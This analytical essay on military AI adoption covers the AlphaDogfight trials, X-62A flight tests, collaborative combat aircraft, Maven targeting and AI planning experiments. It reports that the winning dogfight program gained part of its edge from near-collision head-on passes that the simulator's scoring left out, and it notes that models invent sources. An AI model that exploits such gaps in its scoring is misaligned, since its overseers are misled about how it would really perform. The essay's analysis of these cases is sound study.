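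The strongest entries used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty for the results, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. The simulator ran faster than real time, so a program could fight and crash many times in a short period. Many programs also trained against earlier versions of themselves, so their opponents improved as they did.

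The simulator needed an exact definition of winning. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, give the rule. Each aircraft's gun covered a narrow cone in front of its nose, from 500 to 3,000 feet away. An opponent inside the cone at a distance of d feet took damage every second at the rate of:

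(3000 − d) / 2500

The damage rate was 0.4 at a distance of 2,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet, so a program that closed in from 2,000 to 500 feet did damage two and a half times as fast. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or flew below an altitude of 1,000 feet.

Lockheed Martin's program had three networks with different fighting styles and a fourth that switched between them. The first three each took up to a month to train, and the fourth up to a week. Heron Systems, a company with about 30 employees, trained more than 100 AI pilots with different goals and designs and had its entry fight them repeatedly. According to The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*, this stopped the entry from specialising in one kind of opponent. After four months the leading teams' programs were already flying something like standard fighter manoeuvres.

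*AI Versus Ace* puts the Heron program's practice at 4 billion dogfights, or roughly 12 years of combat experience. Both figures cannot be right, because each fight would have lasted a tenth of a second. The 4 billion were more likely single decisions. Lockheed Martin's program chose between its fighting styles ten times a second, and at that rate:

4,000,000,000 / 10 = 400,000,000 seconds, or about 12.7 years

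The program had practised for the equivalent of twelve years, or about 105,000 hours. The pilot it beat had flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours, so the program had about 50 times as much practice. Only a simulator could have provided that much in under a year.

### The head-on gun attack

Heron's program shot down other programs 213 times and lost 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. It then beat a pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors, in all five fights. Lockheed Martin's program, which came second, also beat a graduate of that course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one company's software.

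The Heron program usually turned straight towards its opponent, fired head-on and broke away at the last moment, sometimes less than 100 feet from a collision. Training rules forbid human pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to make such head-on attacks. The rules prevent accidents, but they also make sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage. The simulator's scoring covered gunfire and low flying but not wreckage, so the program gained part of its advantage by taking a risk that the simulator left out.

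Head-on gunnery was not a new idea, since the Air Force already had rules against practising it. The software added enough accuracy to win almost every time. An air force might reasonably accept the risk with an uncrewed aircraft, especially if it traded a cheap one for an expensive enemy fighter. But it would first need to know how often the attacker survives, which the trials could not measure.

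The match was unequal in other ways. The program received its opponent's exact position and speed, while Banger saw the fight through a low-resolution virtual-reality headset. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that such perfect information was unrealistic. However, Banger could change his tactics between fights, while the program could not learn during the match. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that he survived longer each time but never hit the program's aircraft.

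The final was an early step towards adoption as well as a test. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, said the goal was to earn the respect of fighter pilots, and DARPA broadcast the fights live with expert commentary.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

In 2020 DARPA planned to fly the software on small aircraft by 2021 and then on larger ones in two 16-month phases. Trevithick (2020), in *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*, reported that the results could go to the Air Force around 2024.

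Lockheed Martin's team had already found that the same network gave slightly different outputs on different types of graphics processor, with errors of about one part in a million. The program acted 50 times a second, so the errors built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places. In a real aircraft, wind and imperfect sensors cause much larger errors, which rounding cannot remove.

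The flight tests used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force had converted into a test aircraft. Its original flight computer keeps running alongside the experimental software, according to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight*. A safety pilot can disconnect the software at any time, and the aircraft can do so itself if it detects an unsafe command.

Aviation authorities had long kept machine learning out of flight controls because it was risky and nothing independent could overrule it. The X-62A's safety system was separate from the AI, so engineers could change the AI without proving the whole aircraft safe again. This made the tests much faster. An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, said the team could update a program after a flight and fly it again within hours.

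AI software first flew the X-62A in late 2022. Less than a year after engineers installed it, the aircraft was dogfighting crewed F-16s over California. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, as Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The AI practised defensive manoeuvres before flying nose-to-nose attacks. Safety pilots were aboard throughout and never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

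The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. In the simulator, Heron's program had sometimes come within 100 feet. At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second and 100 feet in about a seventeenth of a second. The flights showed that AI could manoeuvre safely near a crewed aircraft, but they did not test passes as close as 100 feet, the most dangerous part of the tactic that had won in 2020.

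The Air Force announced the dogfights in April 2024 without giving a score. It was therefore reasonable to accept that the software was safe to fly, but there was no public evidence that it could beat a human pilot in the air. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that concentrating on the dogfights missed the point, because they were mainly a way to start testing AI in flight. That is a good reason to value the safety results, but it does not show how well the software would perform in combat.

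Testing has continued since then. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin's *X-62A VISTA* page reported that the aircraft had flown with an AI system trained in simulation to evade missiles.

### The uncrewed wingmen

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is buying uncrewed jets to fly with its crewed fighters. People, not software, came up with this idea. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek already described a pilot who would supervise several aircraft while AI handled tasks such as dogfighting.

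The new aircraft are General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. In June 2026 the Air Force cleared the first of them for production (Scanlon 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). It also awarded contracts for the software that will fly the missions (D'Urso 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*), but three other firms were still competing to supply it (Aviation Week, *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics*).

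The Air Force committed to the airframes before it had finished choosing the AI. This is sensible if the software is easy to replace, because building a fleet takes years and loading a new program takes hours. The RAF did much the same with its radar chain. The risk is that better software will need sensors or computers the aircraft lack.

*Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by the end of July the first Fury built in Ohio had left the production line and General Atomics had begun manufacturing its own aircraft. In July the Air Force also announced the programme's first live missile shot, in which a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile. The YFQ-42A's first shot followed in November. It fired from an internal weapons bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air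 munition* (Stassis, 2026). The next step is a validation event in December, according to *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (DefenseScoop, 2026).

These tests mainly checked the aircraft and the missile. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes an Air Force statement that earlier flights with dummy weapons had checked the aircraft's handling, its data link with the weapon and whether it carried out operators' commands precisely. None of this measures how well the software performs in combat. Firing at medium range is also a different problem from the gun duels of 2020. Javorsek said even then that dogfights would probably become rarer, and that he was using them as a starting point for more demanding missions.

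In September 2026 the Air Force raised its target to at least 500 collaborative combat aircraft by 2032 (Trevithick 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). Meeting that target would require about 77 aircraft a year, or one every five days, from the June production decision to the end of 2032. In October General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help it increase production. The LUCAS drone took far less time, but it copied a proven design.

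### Eleven months of practice and six years since

The approximate timetable is as follows.

| Period | Main work | Months |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 to August 2020 | Training and competition in simulation | 11 |
| August 2020 to late 2022 | Tests on small aircraft, preparation of the X-62A | 28 |
| Late 2022 to the end of 2023 | AI flights and dogfights in the X-62A | 12 |
| January 2024 to December 2026 | Airframes, missiles, contracts and factories, with more AI tests | 35 |

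Simulation took about an eighth of the total time. If the software had needed no practice, the Air Force would have reached its present position at most 11 months sooner. Those 11 months are about 7 per cent of the whole period to the end of 2032, when the fleet is due to be complete.

The share of the 75 months since August 2020 that was spent on the AI is harder to establish, but a third to a half is a fair guess. Most of the rest went on building aircraft, fitting weapons and awarding contracts. The lowest plausible figure for the AI is 16 per cent, which counts only the 12 months of flights in the X-62A. The highest is 53 per cent, which counts the whole period to the end of 2023, although much of that time was spent preparing test aircraft. Work on the software also continued after 2023.

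Budgets and rules are hard to separate from engineering. For example, the old ban on machine learning in flight controls meant the AI could not fly until the X-62A had an independent safety system, but the test pilots would have wanted one even without the ban.

On the day of the final, Javorsek estimated that even if DARPA had a perfect system ready then, it would take about ten years to put it into a fighter such as the F-15 or F-16. He expected it to reach uncrewed aircraft first. His estimate was a guess, but he made it before any of the later delays, and the Air Force's target of 2032 is not far from it.

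These periods also differ from the innovation lag measured in the earlier cases, which starts when the technology is mature. In 2020 the software had flown only in a simulator and was not mature. The X-62A flights suggest 2023 as the earliest reasonable date for maturity, and the production aircraft are still being tested with their weapons. Most of the time since 2019 has therefore gone into making the technology work, and the lag has barely begun.

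Air combat was also an unusually easy subject for machine search. The program had one opponent, a score it could calculate at every moment, and a model of flight that engineers consider very accurate. Few operational concepts have either a clear score or a good model. The rules of the US Navy's carrier war games rested partly on opinion, and a program that played those games a billion times would have become very good at exploiting mistakes in the rules.

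Scoring a whole campaign is harder still. Analysts know how the Gulf War ended but still disagree about what it proved, so it is hard to see what number a program should have maximised when planning it. A program would also need to recognise its targets. Steckler points out that autonomous drones must distinguish working vehicles from wrecked ones and friends from enemies, whereas the AlphaDogfight simulator gave each program the exact position of its only enemy.

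In the table, "search" refers only to learning to dogfight. The Air Force still has to work out how pilots and uncrewed wingmen should fight together.

| Stage | Began | Ended | Overlapped with | Held up the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2019 | 2020 | Validation | No |
| Validation | 2020 | Unfinished in 2026 | All other stages | Yes, until about 2023 |
| Adoption | 2023 or later | Unfinished in 2026 | Validation, fielding | Partly |
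| Fielding | 2026 | Planned for 2032 | Validation, adoption | Yes, from 2026 |

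## What AI can and cannot speed up at each stage

Software learned to dogfight in months, but the Air Force still needs years to build and arm the aircraft that the software will fly. Much of the AI that armed forces use today needs no new aircraft, so staff officers can start using it within weeks to help them read intelligence, choose targets and write plans. But it may speed up their existing work without changing how they fight.

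### Faster targeting in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, from the American software company Palantir, combines images, sensor data and intelligence reports so that staff can find and rank targets. Its development began in 2017, and at first it relied mainly on computer vision, which recognises objects in pictures. Steckler cites figures from an official at the agency that analyses satellite images for the Pentagon. Computer vision raised the number of targets staff processed each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, raised it to 5,000.

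US forces struck far fewer than 5,000 targets a day in the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. They hit about 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Some processed targets are duplicates or unsuitable, but a nearly 15-fold gap is so large that something other than target processing must have limited the campaign, perhaps aircraft, munitions or the number of targets worth hitting. Processing targets even faster would probably have added little.

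The effect of AI on the first day is also uncertain. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in 24 hours, more than double the tempo at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). But Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, cautions in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that AI is not necessarily the reason for that number.

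Steckler concludes that faster targeting has neither brought strategic success nor changed how the United States fights. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, says his forces achieved their military objectives in under 40 days. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

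The result of a war is a poor test of innovation, because a force can lose with new methods and win with old ones. A better test is whether units, tasks and doctrine changed, and there is little sign that they did. American forces worked through a list of targets from the air, as they had in 1991, but faster. The rise from 100 to 5,000 is therefore a gain in operating tempo.

A large gain in tempo can still make a new method possible. When Joseph Reeves cut the time between landings on the carrier Langley, he also made larger air strikes practical. In the war with Iran, AI cut the time to get threat intelligence to American cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to the Washington Institute. The head of Air Force special operations credits the tool with saving many aircraft (Seck 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). Crews who get warnings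 that quickly might be able to fly routes that used to be too dangerous. But someone would have to work out such tactics, test them and teach them, and the innovation lag is the time this takes.

### Search: thousands of plans, but few new methods

One of the first experiments with language models in military planning took place at the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, loaded a model called Hermes with doctrine and academic writing, and students used it during a planning exercise. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) reports that Hermes was good at answering questions about enemy doctrine, although language models then struggled with distances and counting. Jensen and Tadross did not measure whether the plans improved, and Tadross worked for Scale AI. A year later, *COA-GPT* (2024) described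 a system that drafts courses of action (outline plans) within seconds.

The US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH in 2025. In the first, AI tools helped people produce three times as many valid solutions at about the human error rate, according to Breaking Defense. The second and third compared human planners with software.

| | Human planners | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2: strike given targets with given aircraft and weapons | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
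| DASH-3: unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting ship | About 19 minutes, 48 per cent of plans viable | Under a minute, 97 per cent viable for the best tool |

Some of the software's plans in DASH-2 would not have worked. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), a general on the project explained that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The official account, Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, describes the software as about as accurate as people and reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. Both accounts can be true if the human plans also contained many errors, as they did in DASH-3.

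The DASH-3 figures come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026). They overstate the difference between the AI tools and people because they compare the best of several tools with the human average. The organisers also deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had tidied every spreadsheet and rewritten the briefing so that its software could read it. These details come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), which also reports that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

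Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that a force can carry out. If every step took the same time, drafting courses of action instantly would shorten the process by about 8 per cent.

The planners were using weapons they already understood, which matters more for the innovation lag. People and software both received about 20 pages of briefing, with tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. Making good plans from known figures raises the tempo, but search has to find a general way of using a new weapon before anyone has those figures.

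Software could help by suggesting combinations that a staff would never consider. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. But if an expert needed one minute to check each solution, checking 6,000 would take 100 hours. Christopher Denzel argues that the scarcest resource in a headquarters is now the willingness to say no (*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, 2026).

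A program could do the first round of rejecting plans, but it would need a way to score them. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models in military decisions, warns that rewarding enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat the old errors of attrition. A program that scored tank attacks using the assumptions of the 1937 French staff study would have recommended slow tanks.

Language models may help most in the search stage by reading reports. The US Army's doctrine writers at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, have data from exercises and weekly reports on the war in Ukraine. *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan gives AI software 10, 20 or 30 reports at a time and asks what they have in common. He then has it look through existing manuals for ideas that fit the pattern. In 1919 General von Seeckt had about 500 officers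 study the lessons of the First World War. Software could now do much of that reading, but officers would still have to judge which lessons were right.

Writing the manual belongs to adoption. Sampson reports in Army Times that Army doctrine usually takes years to develop, and that one AI tool now speeds up searches for historical examples, a task that could take days. The writers' most common problem is invented sources, such as a 1994 article by a Colonel Jones that never existed. Checking for these uses up some of the time saved, and the saving is small compared with the whole process. The Army took six years to replace its 1976 manual, mainly because officers had to recognise its faults and agree on an alternative.

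### Validation: a longer queue for testing

When AI makes ideas easier to generate but no easier to test, testing is the bottleneck. If a force thinks of ten concepts a year and can test four, its backlog grows by six a year. If AI doubles the number of concepts, the backlog grows by 16 a year. The force still tests only four, so it gains only if it chooses better ones to test.

AI might help with that choice and with the design of each trial. If better design made each trial twice as informative, a force could learn as much from four trials as it now learns from eight.

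A gain that large may be hard to achieve because field exercises are hard to interpret, as the British tank trial of 1934 showed. But good trial design matters most when trials are rare, and the US Navy of the 1920s held its main exercise only once a year. A competent reviewer, human or machine, would have asked why the Bureau of Ordnance was testing continuous aim on land, and would have wanted a second trial before the British army gave up on mixed formations.

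Simulation can make some of these trials cheaper. In *IFPV* (2026), a language model drafts a plan and a simulated enemy reacts to it. The simulation accounts for movement, weapon ranges and chance, then scores the plan. In November 2026, a senior Air Force official predicted that AI would transform the service's war games (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

Simulation is best at showing which physical tests are worth the money. A force that could run a war game thousands of times could find out which assumptions decide the result. If American officers had done this in 1923, they could have varied the number of bombs needed to wreck a flight deck and seen how much the result depended on it. They would still have had to bomb a real deck to learn the true number.

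There is little public evidence of how well complete planning systems work. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, attribute this to military secrecy and commercial confidentiality. One of the few public assessments of a planning tool found that the tool, Donovan, was weak at calculation and at reasoning about geography (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025, *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*).

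Physical tests of difficult equipment can take many years. The US Army's THAAD system, which shoots down ballistic missiles, began testing in 1995, three years after the contract. It failed repeatedly, and the manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The first system entered service only in 2008. Better software might have caught some faults earlier, but the engineers would still have had to test the system by firing it at target missiles.

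The Pentagon has meanwhile reduced its capacity to judge tests by cutting its operational testing office in 2025. Each remaining tester would have to do almost four times as much work to maintain the office's output, so even a very large gain from AI might only make up for the cuts. The services run most tests themselves, and the office is valuable because it can question their results. No independent office checked the Bureau of Ordnance's testing of the Mark 14 torpedo, and the US Navy entered the Second World War with a weapon that often failed.

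Two former heads of testing warn that the cuts could give troops new tools that fail when they are most needed. They may have an interest in defending the office, but the savings are small compared with the risk. According to RAND figures that Steckler cites, testing makes up about 21 per cent of the cost of developing an aircraft and 15 per cent for a guided weapon. This office accounts for only part of that testing cost.

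AI also adds to testers' work because models change often. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release, and by May it had cleared eight companies to supply them for its most secret networks. If each company released a model every three months, the department would have to assess 32 a year, or about one every 11 days. Kane and Chaudhry expect rushed evaluation to backfire, because operators will avoid models whose faults nobody has identified.

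### Adoption: quicker paperwork and the same decisions

AI can help with adoption by drafting contracts and requirements, checking them against regulations, and summarising trial results for the people who control funding. Cheaper trials can also let more officers see a new method for themselves. But officials still have to move budgets, create posts, change promotion rules and take responsibility for the result.

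The US Army's fitness test shows how slow adoption can be even when the technology is trivial. In 2013 the Army began work on replacing its test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run. It introduced a six-event test, changed it repeatedly, made it official in 2022 and replaced it in June 2025. Research took only four of those 12 years. Much of the rest went on logistics, revisions and arguments that drew in Congress.

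Budgets can hold up change even when a service wants it. The Air Force has spent more than a decade trying to retire the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, and spend the money on a replacement better able to survive jamming, but congressional committees dissatisfied with the replacement plans have repeatedly blocked it. Poor promotion prospects are another obstacle. Officers in the Army's AI scholar programme have had worse promotion results than the Army as a whole, the opposite of what successful innovation needs according to Rosen's theory.

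The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 tried to remove obstacles by order, creating a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry think much of this was overdue. Between January and May the number of suppliers on the most secret networks rose from one to eight, which shows that determined leaders can shorten approvals. But the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects, and by mid-August it had said nothing public about their progress.

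The work of making the systems reliable has received less money and fewer people. A presidential memorandum in June made reliable and controllable AI one of its four main aims, but it assigned the work to no office and directed no funding to it. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Like Replicator, the strategy had support from senior leaders but lacked some of the commitments needed to complete adoption.

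Armed forces cannot easily order people to trust a new system. While the US Navy was fighting Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain postponed installing an AI software update because the captain was unsure about using it in combat. Steckler, who heard the story from a defence official, takes it as a sign that doctrine and training were missing. The decision was probably sensible. A captain who relies on an unfamiliar system and loses the ship has to answer for it, and the middle of a missile campaign is a bad time for a crew to learn new software.

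Practice in a safer setting can build trust quickly. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen was sceptical of the tools at the start of DASH-3 but came to find them useful, though she judged some of their answers only "about 80% solutions". She came to trust the software by seeing where it was right and where it needed correcting. A navy could give captains similar practice in simulators before a war, and AI would make those simulators cheaper to build and run.

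The Air Force now hopes to use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with these agents. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that doctrine should set out where AI may inform or speed up a decision, and that commanders should remain responsible for the use of force. Software can draft such rules in minutes, but senior officers have to decide how much risk they will accept.

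Jensen and Tadross suggested in 2023 that integrating AI into military planning might take a generation. Maven has spread much faster than that. By September 2026, more than 100,000 people were using it (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). But Maven helped officers do what they already wanted to do, as railways did for the generals of the American Civil War, who also adopted them quickly. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the same officers would quickly accept AI that made their units or skills less important.

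### Fielding: software is the exception

Distributing and updating software is the fastest part of fielding. A force can copy a program to thousands of computers in a day, and the X-62A's engineers could change the aircraft's software and fly it again within hours. But a new program often needs work before it runs on a unit's equipment. In Ukraine, engineers spend hours making new AI programs run on drones that units have built by hand or with 3D printers.

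Factories can use AI to plan production and find defects, but they still need materials, machines and workers. The growth of AI also slows some military production. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, which builds uncrewed ships, told Steckler that shipbuilders compete with data centres for engines, which the centres use in generators. The Pentagon has requested $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure, and data centres take years to build.

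A shortage of launch equipment can also limit a large drone fleet. Some of the bigger drones in Ukraine need a catapult to take off, and the catapults break after about 20 launches. If each drone flies only once, a force that wants to launch 1,000 a day needs about 50 new or repaired catapults every day. A planning program could spot the shortage in advance, but somebody would still have to build or repair the catapults.

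AI can shorten training mainly by making weapons easier to use. Operators of the US Army's larger drones need at least a year of training before they fly real missions. If software took over navigation and landing, operators could spend that year learning tactics or finish sooner. Units would still have to practise together, because hundreds of drones share the air with helicopters and artillery shells and compete for radio frequencies. In Ukraine, for example, units regularly jam their own side's drones.

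### The case that organisations set the pace

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups. Most fit one or two of the four stages. The exceptions are technical problems, which mainly come before the innovation lag, and human oversight, which mainly affects tempo. For example, pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, but up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Those waits slowed individual attacks but did not make the force slower to learn.

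| Steckler's barrier | Where it mainly causes delay | What AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Before the lag | Design and programming |
| Cultural inertia | Adoption | Little, apart from gathering evidence |
| Bureaucratic processes | Adoption | Drafting and checking documents |
| Political obstacles | Adoption | Little |
| Industrial challenges | Fielding | Factory planning, some production |
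| Testing and evaluation | Validation | Simulation, choice of tests |
| Integration complexities | Adoption and fielding | Training, connecting software |
| Oversight constraints | Operating tempo | Preparing decisions for people |

Steckler builds on the work of two political scientists. Michael Horowitz argues that the speed of adoption depends on money and on how much an organisation has to change to use a technology at scale. Jeffrey Ding calls it an "innovation fallacy" to judge a country's power by what it invents, because the advantage comes from spreading a technology widely. France in 1940 fits both arguments, since it had excellent tanks but its army was organised to use them slowly.

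In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their spread through society. They argue that people and organisations limit how fast a technology spreads, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around the new motors.

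The argument holds even if AI becomes very capable. A brilliant adviser who told the US Navy in 1925 to strike enemy carriers first would not have helped, because the navy already knew this and lacked the engines, ships and pilots to do it. Armed forces also have to use new weapons and systems to learn much of what they need to know. In 1939, the RAF could not have worked out by reasoning alone exactly how its reporting system would cope with mass raids. On this view, faster thinking shifts the delay to experiments, institutions and production, which AI can speed up much less.

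### The case that AI could compress every stage

Researchers at Forethought, a non-profit group that studies the effects of advanced AI, expect far greater changes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) extends the argument to the physical economy. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more of themselves, doubling in number about once a year. Much later, tiny machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

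These works deal with the whole economy, but their reasoning applies to armed forces. Many delays that look physical are partly caused by waiting for mental work. A factory waits for designs, contracts, trained supervisors and solutions to unexpected faults. An AI that could do all this work at once, in thousands of copies, would shorten many of these delays. Robots could also run physical trials day and night.

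Training would change most. Ukraine trained 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, whereas a force whose drones flew themselves would only need to train one program and copy it. The force would also keep its skills when soldiers left. It might avoid the usual struggle over careers, because a government could build it alongside the existing services rather than persuade them to change. If it won battles, the older services would find it hard to keep their budgets.

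Even annual doubling takes time when production starts small. If output doubles every d years, growing from N₀ to N takes:

d × log₂(N / N₀)

If output doubles every year, a hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 years. If better direction of human workers had already raised output tenfold, the remaining tenfold would take 3.3 years. A country with large factories would therefore gain far more in the first few years than one that had to build an industry from almost nothing. The one-year doubling time is a forecast, and a shortage of motors, magnets or chips could lengthen it, as has happened with small American drones.

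### Where the two sides disagree

The main disagreement is over whether AI will assist the people in an organisation or replace them. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from AI that assists people. Maven, the DASH tools and the doctrine writers' software all leave people to check the results and act on them. If that continues, the speed at which people learn, build trust and get promoted will still limit how fast the force can change. The slow progress of military AI up to 2026 is much weaker evidence about a force in which software does most of the work.

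The two sides also disagree about how much a force can learn without fighting. If simulations and robot trials can replace most experience, validation could shrink from years to weeks. The carrier war games are some evidence that they can, since they produced the right idea two decades before the decisive battles. But the games could not show how well aircraft would survive anti-aircraft fire, and a clever enemy will look for situations the simulation left out.

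How much AI can speed up production depends largely on whether robots can soon do ordinary factory and mining work without people. If they can, the high American wages that Steckler describes would matter much less. Otherwise, AI will improve factories that still depend on human workers and foreign parts.

Governments also have to be willing to hand over authority. Fear of losing to a faster rival might persuade them, as fear of bombing persuaded Britain to build its radar chain before the method was complete. But a government that let software rewrite doctrine and equip a force within months could spread a bad idea just as fast. The British army's all-tank brigades were a bad idea that did harm even though it spread slowly. Leaders who understood this risk would keep human approval and independent tests for the most dangerous systems, and accept some delay as a result.
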